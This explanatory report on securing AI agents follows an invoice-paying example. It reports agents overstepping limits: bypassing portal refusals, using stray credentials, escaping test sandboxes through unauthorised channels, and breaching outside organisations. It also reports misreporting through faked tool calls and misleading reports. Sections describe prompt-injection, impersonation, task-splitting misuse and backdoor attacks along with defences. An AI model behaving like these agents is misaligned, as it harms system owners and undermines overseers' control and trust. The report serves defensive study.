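| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
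| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Opus 5, 2026 benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Some scenarios are probably much easier to exploit than others. In the coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and succeeded in 0.56 percent of them, or about 45 times. If every scenario were equally easy to exploit, about 27 would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. With Anthropic's probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, that number fell to four. Counts like these are noisy, however. For Mythos 5, the attacker succeeded in 11 scenarios with the probes and 8 without them.

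Real attackers also face obstacles that testers don't. Anthropic points out that attackers usually don't know the details of the target system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. A fraudster who sends the company 100 fake invoices will probably alert someone well before the hundredth. Each attempt also exposes a bank account he had to open or borrow, and the bank may close it after the first complaint.

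These obstacles limit the number of attempts on one company more than the total number of attempts. A fraudster can test emails privately on the same commercial model until one works, then send one email to each of 5,000 companies. If all of them used an agent that failed 0.2 percent of the time, about ten would pay.

For a single company, the risk depends heavily on the model. Suppose five of the month's 1,000 invoices carry instructions as effective as those in the 2026 benchmark. One would succeed about every eight years at a success rate of 0.2 percent per attempt, or every six or seven months at 3.1 percent. At either rate, such payments would be far rarer than the agent's ordinary mistakes, but the fraudster chooses the amount, and the company's bank login has no payment limit.

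### People who simply ask

An outsider may be able to manipulate an agent without hidden text. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave a group of agents their own email accounts, file storage, chat access and control of a computer, then had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. Each agent had an owner, and other people could write to it but had no authority over it. The study examined whether this lack of authority would affect how the agents responded.

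Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 often listed files, transferred data and carried out commands for people who were not their owners, as long as the requests didn't look openly harmful. In another case, a man who was not the owner of Ash, an agent running on the open model Kimi K2.5, accused it of a privacy breach and claimed to be short of time. Ash gave him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, it gave him nine emails unrelated to him.

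Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number, but then disclosed it, along with bank details, when asked for the full text of the email that contained it. Refusing requests that name a secret gives little protection if a more innocent-sounding request can obtain it.

Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how often failures happen. They also gave the agents very few restrictions. Some attacks failed. Agents recognised an injection broadcast to several of them as a violation, and refused to help fake the sender of an email. But the examples show that a confident tone and a plausible reason can be enough to make an agent comply when it has no way of checking who is writing. Someone could try the same thing by emailing the invoice agent as "the new head of accounts".

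### Misuse by authorised users

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which directed the agent at about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Human operators chose the targets and approved the important decisions, but the agent did most of the technical work. The operators told the agent that it was doing legitimate security testing and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless individually.

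Defences against prompt injection would not have helped, because they are meant to keep an agent following its user's instructions, and here the user was the attacker. An agent that followed those instructions more reliably would have been more useful for espionage. Training the model to refuse harmful requests from anyone can help.

Anthropic tests how its models handle misuse by giving each one 61 malicious requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, ten times each. Opus 5 refused 89 percent of the malicious requests and helped with 99.8 percent of the permitted ones. Sonnet 5 refused 92 percent of the malicious requests but helped with only 92 percent of the permitted ones. Some refusals of permitted requests are hard to avoid, because a malicious request and a permitted one may be worded identically. For example, scanning a network for weaknesses can be a crime or a routine job, depending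 on who owns the network.

Splitting a job into harmless-looking pieces exploits this uncertainty. Account monitoring works better against it, because the provider can examine thousands of requests together and notice that they add up to a break-in. It can then close the account and warn the targets. But monitoring often detects a campaign only after it has begun, and the provider can't monitor someone who runs an openly available model on their own computers.

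Providers can also restrict who can use a model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

Model refusals and provider monitoring will do little to stop a dishonest employee at the invoice company. If someone in purchasing adds a fake supplier, creates an order and tells the agent to pay, each request looks like normal business to the model and the provider. The company has to rely on the controls it would use without an agent, such as requiring a second person to approve each new supplier.

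### Compromised components

A tool supplier can attack by manipulating the model or by bypassing it. The list of tools is part of every prompt, so a malicious tool's description can put a planted instruction into every job. A malicious tool can also copy the company's data while carrying out a normal request. The model would receive only the expected result, so its resistance to injection would not prevent the theft.

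A compromised model is harder still to detect. Someone who tampers with its training can make it behave normally until a particular phrase appears, and a test that doesn't include the phrase won't reveal the tampering. Average performance on ordinary invoices won't reveal it either, just as it doesn't reveal errors on the rare invoice layout.

The Gray Swan competitions tested planted text rather than compromised components, so their success rates don't apply here. But planted text can lead to compromised components. In some of Dziemian and colleagues' coding scenarios, the planted text contained instructions to add a backdoor to the software the agent was working on. A company whose agent complied would then pass the compromised code on to its customers.

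Agents may also carry out supply-chain attacks themselves. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, independent testers found that Astra tried simulated attacks on the volunteers who maintain widely used software and created fake identities in the process. Winning a maintainer's trust used to take a human attacker a lot of patience, and agents could make it much easier.

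A company that checks a component only when installing it can miss harmful changes in later updates. A tool that was safe in January may run different code in March if someone steals its developer's password and releases an altered update. The company can keep using one version until it has reviewed the next. These reviews also delay security fixes, so someone has to do them promptly.

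## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Choosing a robust model and reviewing suppliers' updates make it less likely that someone will mislead the invoice agent. The company can also assume that someone eventually will, and arrange its software so that a misled agent can't do much harm. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage the failure could do. Training has steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents gain access to more systems.

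*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) requires that untrusted text be unable to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. The model can't guarantee this, because the text may already have changed the model's behavior. Ordinary software therefore has to block any harmful action, even if the model requests it.

Training and filtering make attacks less likely to succeed but don't make harmful actions impossible. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences using a language model that repeatedly rewrote the planted text. The model was told only whether each version had worked, not which defence was in use. PIGuard, a filter built to detect injections, had stopped all of a benchmark's fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28 percent of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Five defences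 had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that agent, and only one of them, Progent, remained effective against the rewritten attacks. Progent limits the agent's tool calls to those the user's request needs, rather than trying to recognise injections.

### Permissions for one task at a time

Progent applies least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the permissions the current task needs. Companies usually approximate this with roles. Everyone in accounts, for example, gets a login that covers whatever the department might have to do in a year.

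Fixed roles are a poor fit for agents. The invoice agent's role would have to include permission to make payments, so the agent could pay anyone even while reading a stranger's attachment. A clerk has the same permission while opening the same email, but the clerk can't be tricked into using it by a hidden paragraph. A misled agent could also send hundreds of payments before anyone noticed the first.

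The harness can instead issue permissions that cover one task and then expire. When the chair firm's invoice arrives, the agent gets read access to that email, the firm's record and its orders. Once code has confirmed the order, the delivery and the account number, the harness permits one payment of €4,200 to the account on file within the next ten minutes. The code has to set these limits from the company's own records, because if the model could choose its own permissions, a text that misled it could also lead it to choose broader ones.

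| System | Read | Write or pay | Limits that code enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice mailbox | The current email | Move the email to an archive | No deleting or forwarding |
| Supplier file | The current supplier's record | Nothing | Only a clerk can change bank details |
| Orders and delivery notes | The current supplier's | Nothing | |
| Ledger | The current supplier's entries | Add an entry | No changing or deleting old entries |
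| Bank | The status of the agent's own payments | Pay once per invoice | At most €10,000 and never more than the order; only to the account on file; a daily total for all payments |
| Outgoing email | Nothing | Send a standard payment notice | Only to the address on file; no free text or attachments |

Without write access to the supplier file, the agent can no longer add a new account number and then pay it. The standard payment notice prevents the agent from emailing private data to an outsider.

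### Isolating files and the network

These permissions cover what the agent does through its tools, but many agents also write and run programs. If the invoice agent wrote a program to open an unusual spreadsheet, that program could also search the computer for passwords. A sandbox prevents this by having the operating system block access to everything except listed folders and servers.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secrets it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could tamper with the system, escape the sandbox and then connect to the network.

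Passwords are safest outside the sandbox where the agent runs. When Anthropic's coding agent runs in the cloud, it sends changes to a separate program, which attaches the real login only after checking that the changes are going to the permitted place. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which is that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that finds a "creative" path. A company could put a similar gateway between its agent and its bank. The agent would send a payment request, and the gateway would check the payee and amount before adding the bank login.

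Sandboxing can also make an agent more convenient to use. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced requests for human permission by 84 percent in its own work, because the agent could act freely inside the sandbox.

But companies need to check what the boundary includes. According to Anthropic's product documentation, the sandbox for individual commands doesn't cover everything in a session. Users have to run the whole agent inside a sandbox to put built-in tools and outside tool servers behind the same boundary.

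### Separating the plan from the data

Neither a sandbox nor a permission table can determine whether a permitted action is one that the principal asked for. An assistant that may send email, for example, could send a permitted email that only an attacker wanted. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses this by fixing the plan before the agent reads any outside text. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

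1. A planner model receives the trusted request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program for the whole job.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The results do not go back to the planner.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, the reader, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the reader's answer as a value that the program can use.
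4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with who may see it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy inspects the tool, the values it will receive and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. Policies are short functions that people write in advance.

For the company's instructions, the planner might write this program:

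```
for order in open_purchase_orders():
    email = find_invoice(order)
    if email:
        bill = reader("Amount and account number?", email)
        account = supplier_file(order.supplier).account
        if (bill.amount == order.amount <= 10000
                and bill.account == account
                and delivered(order)
                and not already_paid(order)):
            pay(account, order.amount)
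        else:
            refer_to_clerk(order, email)
```

Now the fraudster sends his altered invoice for €4,200, with his own account number and the hidden paragraph. The paragraph can't affect the planner, which wrote the program without seeing the email. It may mislead the reader, but the reader can only return an amount and an account number. If it returns the fraudster's account number, the comparison with the supplier file fails, so the fraudster isn't paid and the invoice goes to a clerk. If the paragraph makes the reader return the chair firm's real number, the comparison succeeds and the chair firm receives the money it is owed.

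The labels protect the company if the planner writes a worse program. Suppose the program sent the payment to the account number that the reader found in the email. That number would be labeled as coming from outside, and a policy that allows payments only to account numbers from the supplier file would block the payment. A policy could also stop the program from emailing the supplier file to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

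Starting from the open purchase orders also avoids a problem with the labels. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example policy that refuses a transfer if the payee or the amount comes from an untrusted source. If the program instead looked up whichever supplier the email named, the email would have helped select the account. A strict policy would then refuse every payment, and a looser one would let an outsider choose which supplier gets paid.

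### What the separation costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases (*AgentDojo*, 2024). Agents work in simulated banking, travel, office and team-chat systems, with attacks planted where text from outsiders would normally appear. Code then checks what happened, such as whether money moved (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026).

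*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run comparing two defences, CaMeL and Progent. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. Progent let at least 20 attacks through and completed 59 tasks. The developers of a competing system ran this comparison and had to adapt the published code of both defences, which may have affected the results.

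Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 97 tasks without any attacks. It completed 49 and failed 22, while policies blocked most or all of the other 26. It completed only six of the 16 banking tasks, which most resemble the invoice job, and policies blocked up to eight. A policy against paying account numbers found in files will also block a legitimate bill if the number appears only in the file.

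Undefended agents complete considerably more tasks than agents using CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that four of five models completed 73 to 89 percent of AgentDojo's tasks without a defence, while the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed 23 percent. These results give only a rough idea of how much CaMeL reduces task completion, because the tests used different models.

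The same researchers made a fairer comparison on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, by running each model with and without CaMeL. With CaMeL, the success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that can't find a delivery note can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its planner included that step in the program. In some runs, one agent returned data for a period near the one requested, and the program used it without detecting the error.

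Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured security in a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each setup. They used no policies, so the results show the effect of separating the plan from the data.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, every agent under CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
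| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made no measurable difference for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the model is immune, because attackers who adapt their texts might still succeed. A company using CaMeL with such a model would complete fewer tasks in exchange for protection against attacks that this benchmark doesn't include. That may be worthwhile for payments, where a single successful attack can be expensive, but less so for sorting mail.

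### Simpler designs

CaMeL is the most elaborate of six designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare. All six give up some of an agent's flexibility for security.

| Design | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Text in the results can't influence the model | The model can't react to what it finds, and developers must write every action in advance |
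| Plan then execute: the model lists its tool calls before reading outside text | Outside text can't add a tool call, though it can change what a call contains | The agent can't choose its next step from the last result |
| Map-reduce: a separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | One document can't affect how the agent handles another | The job must divide into separate documents and short answers |
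| Dual LLM: a planner with tools refers to outside text only by a variable name | Outside text can't reach the model that has tools | The planner can't reason about the text |
| Code then execute, as in CaMeL: the planner writes a full program | Outside text can't add steps to the program | The planner must foresee every situation |
| Context minimisation: the harness deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | A malicious message can't influence the final answer | The answer can't reflect details that the query left out |

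To illustrate map-reduce, the researchers describe an agent that searches files for the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it contains an invoice. At worst, a malicious file will be counted as an invoice, which its sender could also have achieved by sending a fake one.

Whether a model or a programmer should write the plan depends on how much the work varies. A personal assistant gets a different request every time, so it needs a model to write each plan. The company pays invoices the same way every time, so a programmer could write the program above once, test it and have a colleague review it. The company would then need a language model only to read the invoices, not to plan the work, so there would be no planning mistakes by a model. Unusual cases, such as a credit note or a bill for half an order, would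 go to a clerk until someone extended the program.

### What still gets through

Even a fixed plan can lead to a bad result if an outsider supplies false data. Suppose a supplier bills the company for chairs it never sent and provides a forged delivery note. The program finds an order, a delivery note and the right account, so it pays. The supplier has caused the program to pay an invoice it should have referred to a clerk, without adding any step to the program.

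In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this kind of attack branch steering and demonstrate it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. A plan for web browsing usually includes a step for closing cookie notices. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, so an agent that tried to close it would open the attacker's website. Policies help little here, because a click can be harmless or harmful depending on what is under the pointer. Comparing the screen with the page's code, or asking a second model, makes the attack harder but can't rule it out.

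Planning everything in advance is also difficult for such agents. The plans in Foerster and colleagues' system contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan consisted of alternatives that a given run never used. The system kept at most 57 percent of the performance that leading models achieved without the restriction.

Some tasks let an outsider decide what the agent does. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and told the agent to follow whatever instructions a text contained. "Pay this invoice" names the action and leaves only the details to the document, but "Deal with whatever this supplier wants" lets the supplier choose the action too, so software has no trusted plan to enforce. A company can avoid this by giving its agent a short list of permitted responses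 to suppliers.

Policies also protect only against problems that the people writing them anticipated. CaMeL checks each tool call separately, so its policies can't easily express a requirement about the whole job, such as resolving every incident that the agent opens. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program against such rules before any tool runs. It caught all seven unsafe plans in their test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had deliberately chosen rules whose violations they expected CaMeL to miss. CaMeLoT could require the invoice agent to look for an earlier payment before making a new one, but only if someone had thought to write that rule.

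Protecting each agent separately may still leave gaps between them. In one experiment, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to summarise job applications and send the summary to a coworker. One agent read the database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. An instruction planted in the database passed safely through the first agent and the coordinator as data. But the coordinator's program then included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, so it followed the instruction and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

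The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, no attack in their version of AgentDojo succeeded. The company would need the same protection if one agent read its invoices and another paid them.

The isolating software can have flaws too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical study of such systems, criticised how CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels. Suppose a program starts with "dispute = no" and changes it to "yes" only if the reader finds a complaint in the email. If the reader finds none, the value stays "no" and keeps its trusted label, although the email determined the outcome. A policy that relies on that label can then approve an action it should refuse. The study also found that CaMeL can leak information when it retries a failed program,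 because each refusal reveals something about the data. The labelling problem is a fault in the interpreter rather than the general approach, since the study proves that in its own small programming language, data labelled untrusted can't influence a value labelled trusted.

### What developers and governments have adopted

Sandboxes are now common in coding agents. Anthropic uses the operating system's isolation features for Claude Code on users' computers and separate isolation software for Claude.ai. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, its agents had no network access by default and could edit files only in the current workspace. These sandboxes limit what a misled model can reach, but the same model still reads outside text and chooses the next action.

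Government guidance also focuses on permissions. Singapore's framework for agents tells developers to limit each agent's tools to what it needs, and China's industry ministry advises against giving agents administrator privileges. Neither makes least privilege a legal requirement.

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States published joint guidance on adopting agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). In its announcement, CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, listed privilege escalation, in which an agent gains more access than anyone intended, among the new risks. The guidance also advises organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, because the alternatives may carry less risk. The reviewed program would be such an alternative for most of the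 company's 1,000 monthly invoices.

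## When an agent exceeds its authority without an attacker

The invoice agent was still working on its assigned task when it retried a returned payment with the account number printed on the invoice, but nobody had permitted it to do that. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic overstepped on a larger scale by entering the systems of organisations that had not agreed to be accessed.

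### Authority and technical access

An agent's authority is usually narrower than its technical access, meaning everything its credentials and the software around it let it do. If the agent finds a password or a software flaw during a job, its access can grow, but it has no more authority until someone entitled to give permission does so.

A principal can give permission only for what it controls. The company can let its agent read the company's ledger but not the chair firm's. When an agent uses someone else's system, its authority also depends on that system's owner. The owner often sets limits through software, for example by refusing a login.

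Most limits on an agent's authority are unwritten because people take them for granted. One rough test of whether an agent has exceeded them is whether the principal, and the owner of any other system involved, would have agreed to the action if asked first. Three versions of the invoice agent show where this test works and where it doesn't.

Suppose the agent needs a delivery note, but the warehouse system refuses its login. It finds the warehouse manager's password in a shared folder, logs in with it, finds the note and pays the chair firm the right amount. The agent has exceeded its authority, because the company issued that password to the manager, and the agent could already tell from the refused login that it wasn't permitted to go further. Someone left the password in the folder by mistake, and that didn't give the agent permission to use it. A benchmark that checks only the final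 state would still count this as a success.

Or suppose an invoice for €14,000 arrives. The company's instructions send anything above €10,000 to a clerk, but the agent makes two payments of €7,000. If the bank gateway checks only the size of each payment, both go through. Neither payment looks wrong alone, so the company has to judge the agent's authority over the whole trajectory. (A rule in code that allows one payment per invoice would have stopped the second.)

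In the third version, a delivery note is missing and the agent emails the chair firm to ask for it. The instructions don't mention such emails, but a clerk would probably send one too. If the agent adds that the company will pay today in return for a quick answer, it has made a promise on the company's behalf. Managers might well disagree about whether that was acceptable, and the company can settle this only with a written decision.

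### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental model a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health agency. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California), it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, run by a different agency, Services Australia.

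The portal refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent found a way around the refusals. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

OpenAI noticed 54 days later. The Hugging Face breach in July had prompted it to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia 29 days after that, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent its email of 10 September to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it the next day. They confirmed the vulnerability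 on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email.

The agency had not noticed the intrusion on its own. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but OpenAI's statement of 28 September listed credentials among what the model had retrieved.

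OpenAI's review found activity at other Australian agencies. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, at first described the agents' contact with three of them as "entirely normal". OpenAI's later statement was less reassuring, and TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* describes a fourth case that OpenAI added afterwards.

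| Service | What the agents obtained | Had the owner permitted it? |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales crime statistics | Configuration data, operational logs | Unclear: the public tool itself supplied the credentials |
| Victorian health reporting | Configuration data, aggregate survey results | Unclear: the agents used an exposed access key, and OpenAI says the answer depends on the agency's policies |
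| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Aggregate statistics, apparently public | Yes for the statistics; the agents also tried to bypass access controls, but failed |
| New South Wales fire history | Information about the database's structure | No: the agency had not meant to expose it |

The Victorian case closely resembles that of the invoice agent with the warehouse manager's password, except that neither people outside the Victorian agency nor an agent that finds such a key can easily tell whom the key was meant for.

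### Breaches during security tests

The breach of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, began during an OpenAI test of hacking skills. OpenAI was running several models with reduced safeguards, and the main one was an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but according to OpenAI, they communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems.

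The first action that Hugging Face recovered dates from 9 July, according to Dubach, a blogger who summarised its report. The agents entered its production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and, on 13 July, cut the agents off without knowing whose they were. The daily totals in the report add up to 17,613 actions. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI identified the models as its own five days later.

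OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. Its technical report describes agents using an internal system to communicate in unexpected ways in May, then compromising that system and causing an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) also mentions. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened in misconfigured evaluations going back to April. They involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. As at OpenAI, models whose task was to attack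 something attacked targets outside the test.

### How Australia responded

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the company's handling of the Medicare case. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation is to "consider" mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and agentic cyber incidents within a fixed time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no reporting duty.

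The government also plans safety standards for the leading AI developers, with independent evaluation of their models and a regulator to enforce the standards. A parliamentary committee has since made 46 recommendations, according to *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman. One would stop regulators from penalising a company using certain information it was legally required to report. This could make companies less inclined to delay reporting, but a reporting duty doesn't help a company notice a breach, and OpenAI did not notice this one for 54 days.

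Criminal law does not yet fit these cases well. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Officials are now considering an offence of "failure to prevent", which could apply to a company even if none of its staff intended the intrusion.

### Four explanations

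These cases have at least four possible explanations. Each predicts different conditions under which agents overstep and suggests a different fix. In the last row, a "goal" means only an outcome that a model's actions tend to bring about across many situations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions left limits unstated | Agents overstep much less once someone writes the limits down | State the limits, including what to do when blocked |
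| Training rewarded completing the task | Agents overstep when they get stuck, and stop once the task is done | Reward agents for stopping and reporting; count an answer obtained without permission as a failure |
| The environment was misconfigured | The same model does no harm outside once the gaps are closed | Close network routes, remove stray credentials and monitor |
| The model has goals at odds with its principal's | Agents overstep even where it doesn't help the task, and hide it | Retrain or withdraw the model, and use controls that don't depend on its cooperation |

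Unstated limits explain the invoice agent's email to the chair firm better than they explain the Medicare case. OpenAI intended its model to use only published statistics, and if the task didn't mention this, the model broke no written rule. But the portal's refusals were also a limit. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Writing a rule down is not always enough either. The Replit agent deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to.

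The Medicare case fits the second explanation much better. The agent failed at one agency, moved to another, and kept looking for the same figure after it got in. The Hugging Face evidence also supports this explanation. Adrien Carreira, who helped write that company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune reports that the agents were looking for answers to the test, whereas METR's investigation in August concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Either would have helped them score better.

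Nobody has shown that rewards in training caused this behaviour. To show it, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards and compare how often they overstep. Fixing the behaviour by changing the rewards may also be difficult, since the GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports after OpenAI had started rewarding models for admitting failure.

Misconfigured environments explain how far the agents got. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, and OpenAI's had an unintended route to the internet. Some of the gaps were in other organizations' systems. Willison quotes the chief technology officer of Modal, a cloud company, as saying that one of its customers had left a service open to anyone on the internet and that the agent had used it. The Medicare portal was an old system that the government now wants to replace. But misconfiguration doesn't explain why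 an agent looked for a gap, so this explanation complements the one about training, and a company would need both remedies.

OpenAI's first changes are mostly to the environment. It has blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and serves stored copies of web pages instead. It also says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff. These measures protect outsiders from the next model with the same tendency, but they don't remove it. Blocking live access also doesn't suit the many customers who want agents that can use the live web.

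There is some evidence of goals at odds with the principal's, but it is weaker. The agents in the Hugging Face case used unauthorised channels, and some transcripts contained faked tool calls. OpenAI calls the models' actions "misaligned" with their assigned tasks, which describes their behaviour without explaining it. An agent that pursues a high score instead of the skill the test is meant to measure does have a goal its principal doesn't share, but it may have acquired that goal through ordinary training on scores, in which case the second and fourth explanations overlap. Stronger evidence of a separate goal would be an agent that kept its access after getting its answer, or broke in where doing so couldn't help with the task.

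A company could look for such signs before deployment by putting a dummy password in a test copy of its systems. The agent would need the password to pay an invoice in some runs but not in others, and half of the runs in each group would include a written rule against using other people's credentials. If the agent used the password only when the rule was absent, the instructions were at fault. If it broke the rule, but only when stuck, that would suggest a tendency to put completing tasks above following rules. Breaking the rule to pay invoices it could have paid without the password would be more worrying. Good behaviour would be weaker evidence, since a model might recognise the test.

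### How far the cases generalise

The breaches at Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure are weak evidence of how often an office agent would break into a server, because the developers had asked the models to attack systems and OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards. The Medicare case is more relevant because the task was an ordinary research question that a customer might ask. However, it also involved an internal model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so it doesn't show that those products would do the same.

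How often this happens is also uncertain. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs and has notified over 100 organisations. If all the notifications came from that review, there was roughly one for every ten million or more runs. But one organisation may have been affected by many runs, the review may have missed cases, and most runs probably never met a barrier that the agent had reason to get around. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a far higher rate, with 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Those 10 runs averaged almost two such actions each, so an agent that oversteps once may be more likely to do so again, but 10 runs are too few to be sure.

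For the company, the number of invoices on which the agent gets stuck matters more than the total. If the agent lacks something it needs on 30 of the month's 1,000 invoices, and oversteps its authority on one in 50 of those, the company will have a case about every seven weeks. Safeguards against hacking would probably not help much, because the agent can split a payment or promise a supplier early payment without any hacking. The OpenAI agent that made a purchase without confirmation overstepped in a similarly ordinary way.

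Most of what the public knows about the Medicare agent's behaviour comes from OpenAI, which benefits if people see the breach as an accident caused by the agent's persistence. OpenAI volunteered the case, and its account may well be right. But the government has kept the findings of its own review private, so outsiders can't yet compare OpenAI's explanation with an independent one.

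## Auditability: what a record must contain and prove

OpenAI could work out what its model had done on the Medicare portal because it had kept records of the run, but outsiders have mostly had to rely on OpenAI's account of what those records contain. A company that wants to be accountable for its agents needs records detailed enough to reconstruct events and a way to show others that nobody has altered them.

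An agent is auditable if authorised people can reconstruct and verify what it did, on whose authority and on what inputs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this property from auditing, the work of examining the evidence, and from accountability, the ability to determine whether a system followed its rules and who was responsible if it didn't. By these definitions, the Medicare run was at least partly auditable in June, but OpenAI didn't audit it until August. The paper argues that no agent can be accountable without being auditable. Auditability isn't enough, though, since a company can have perfect records and never hold anyone responsible.

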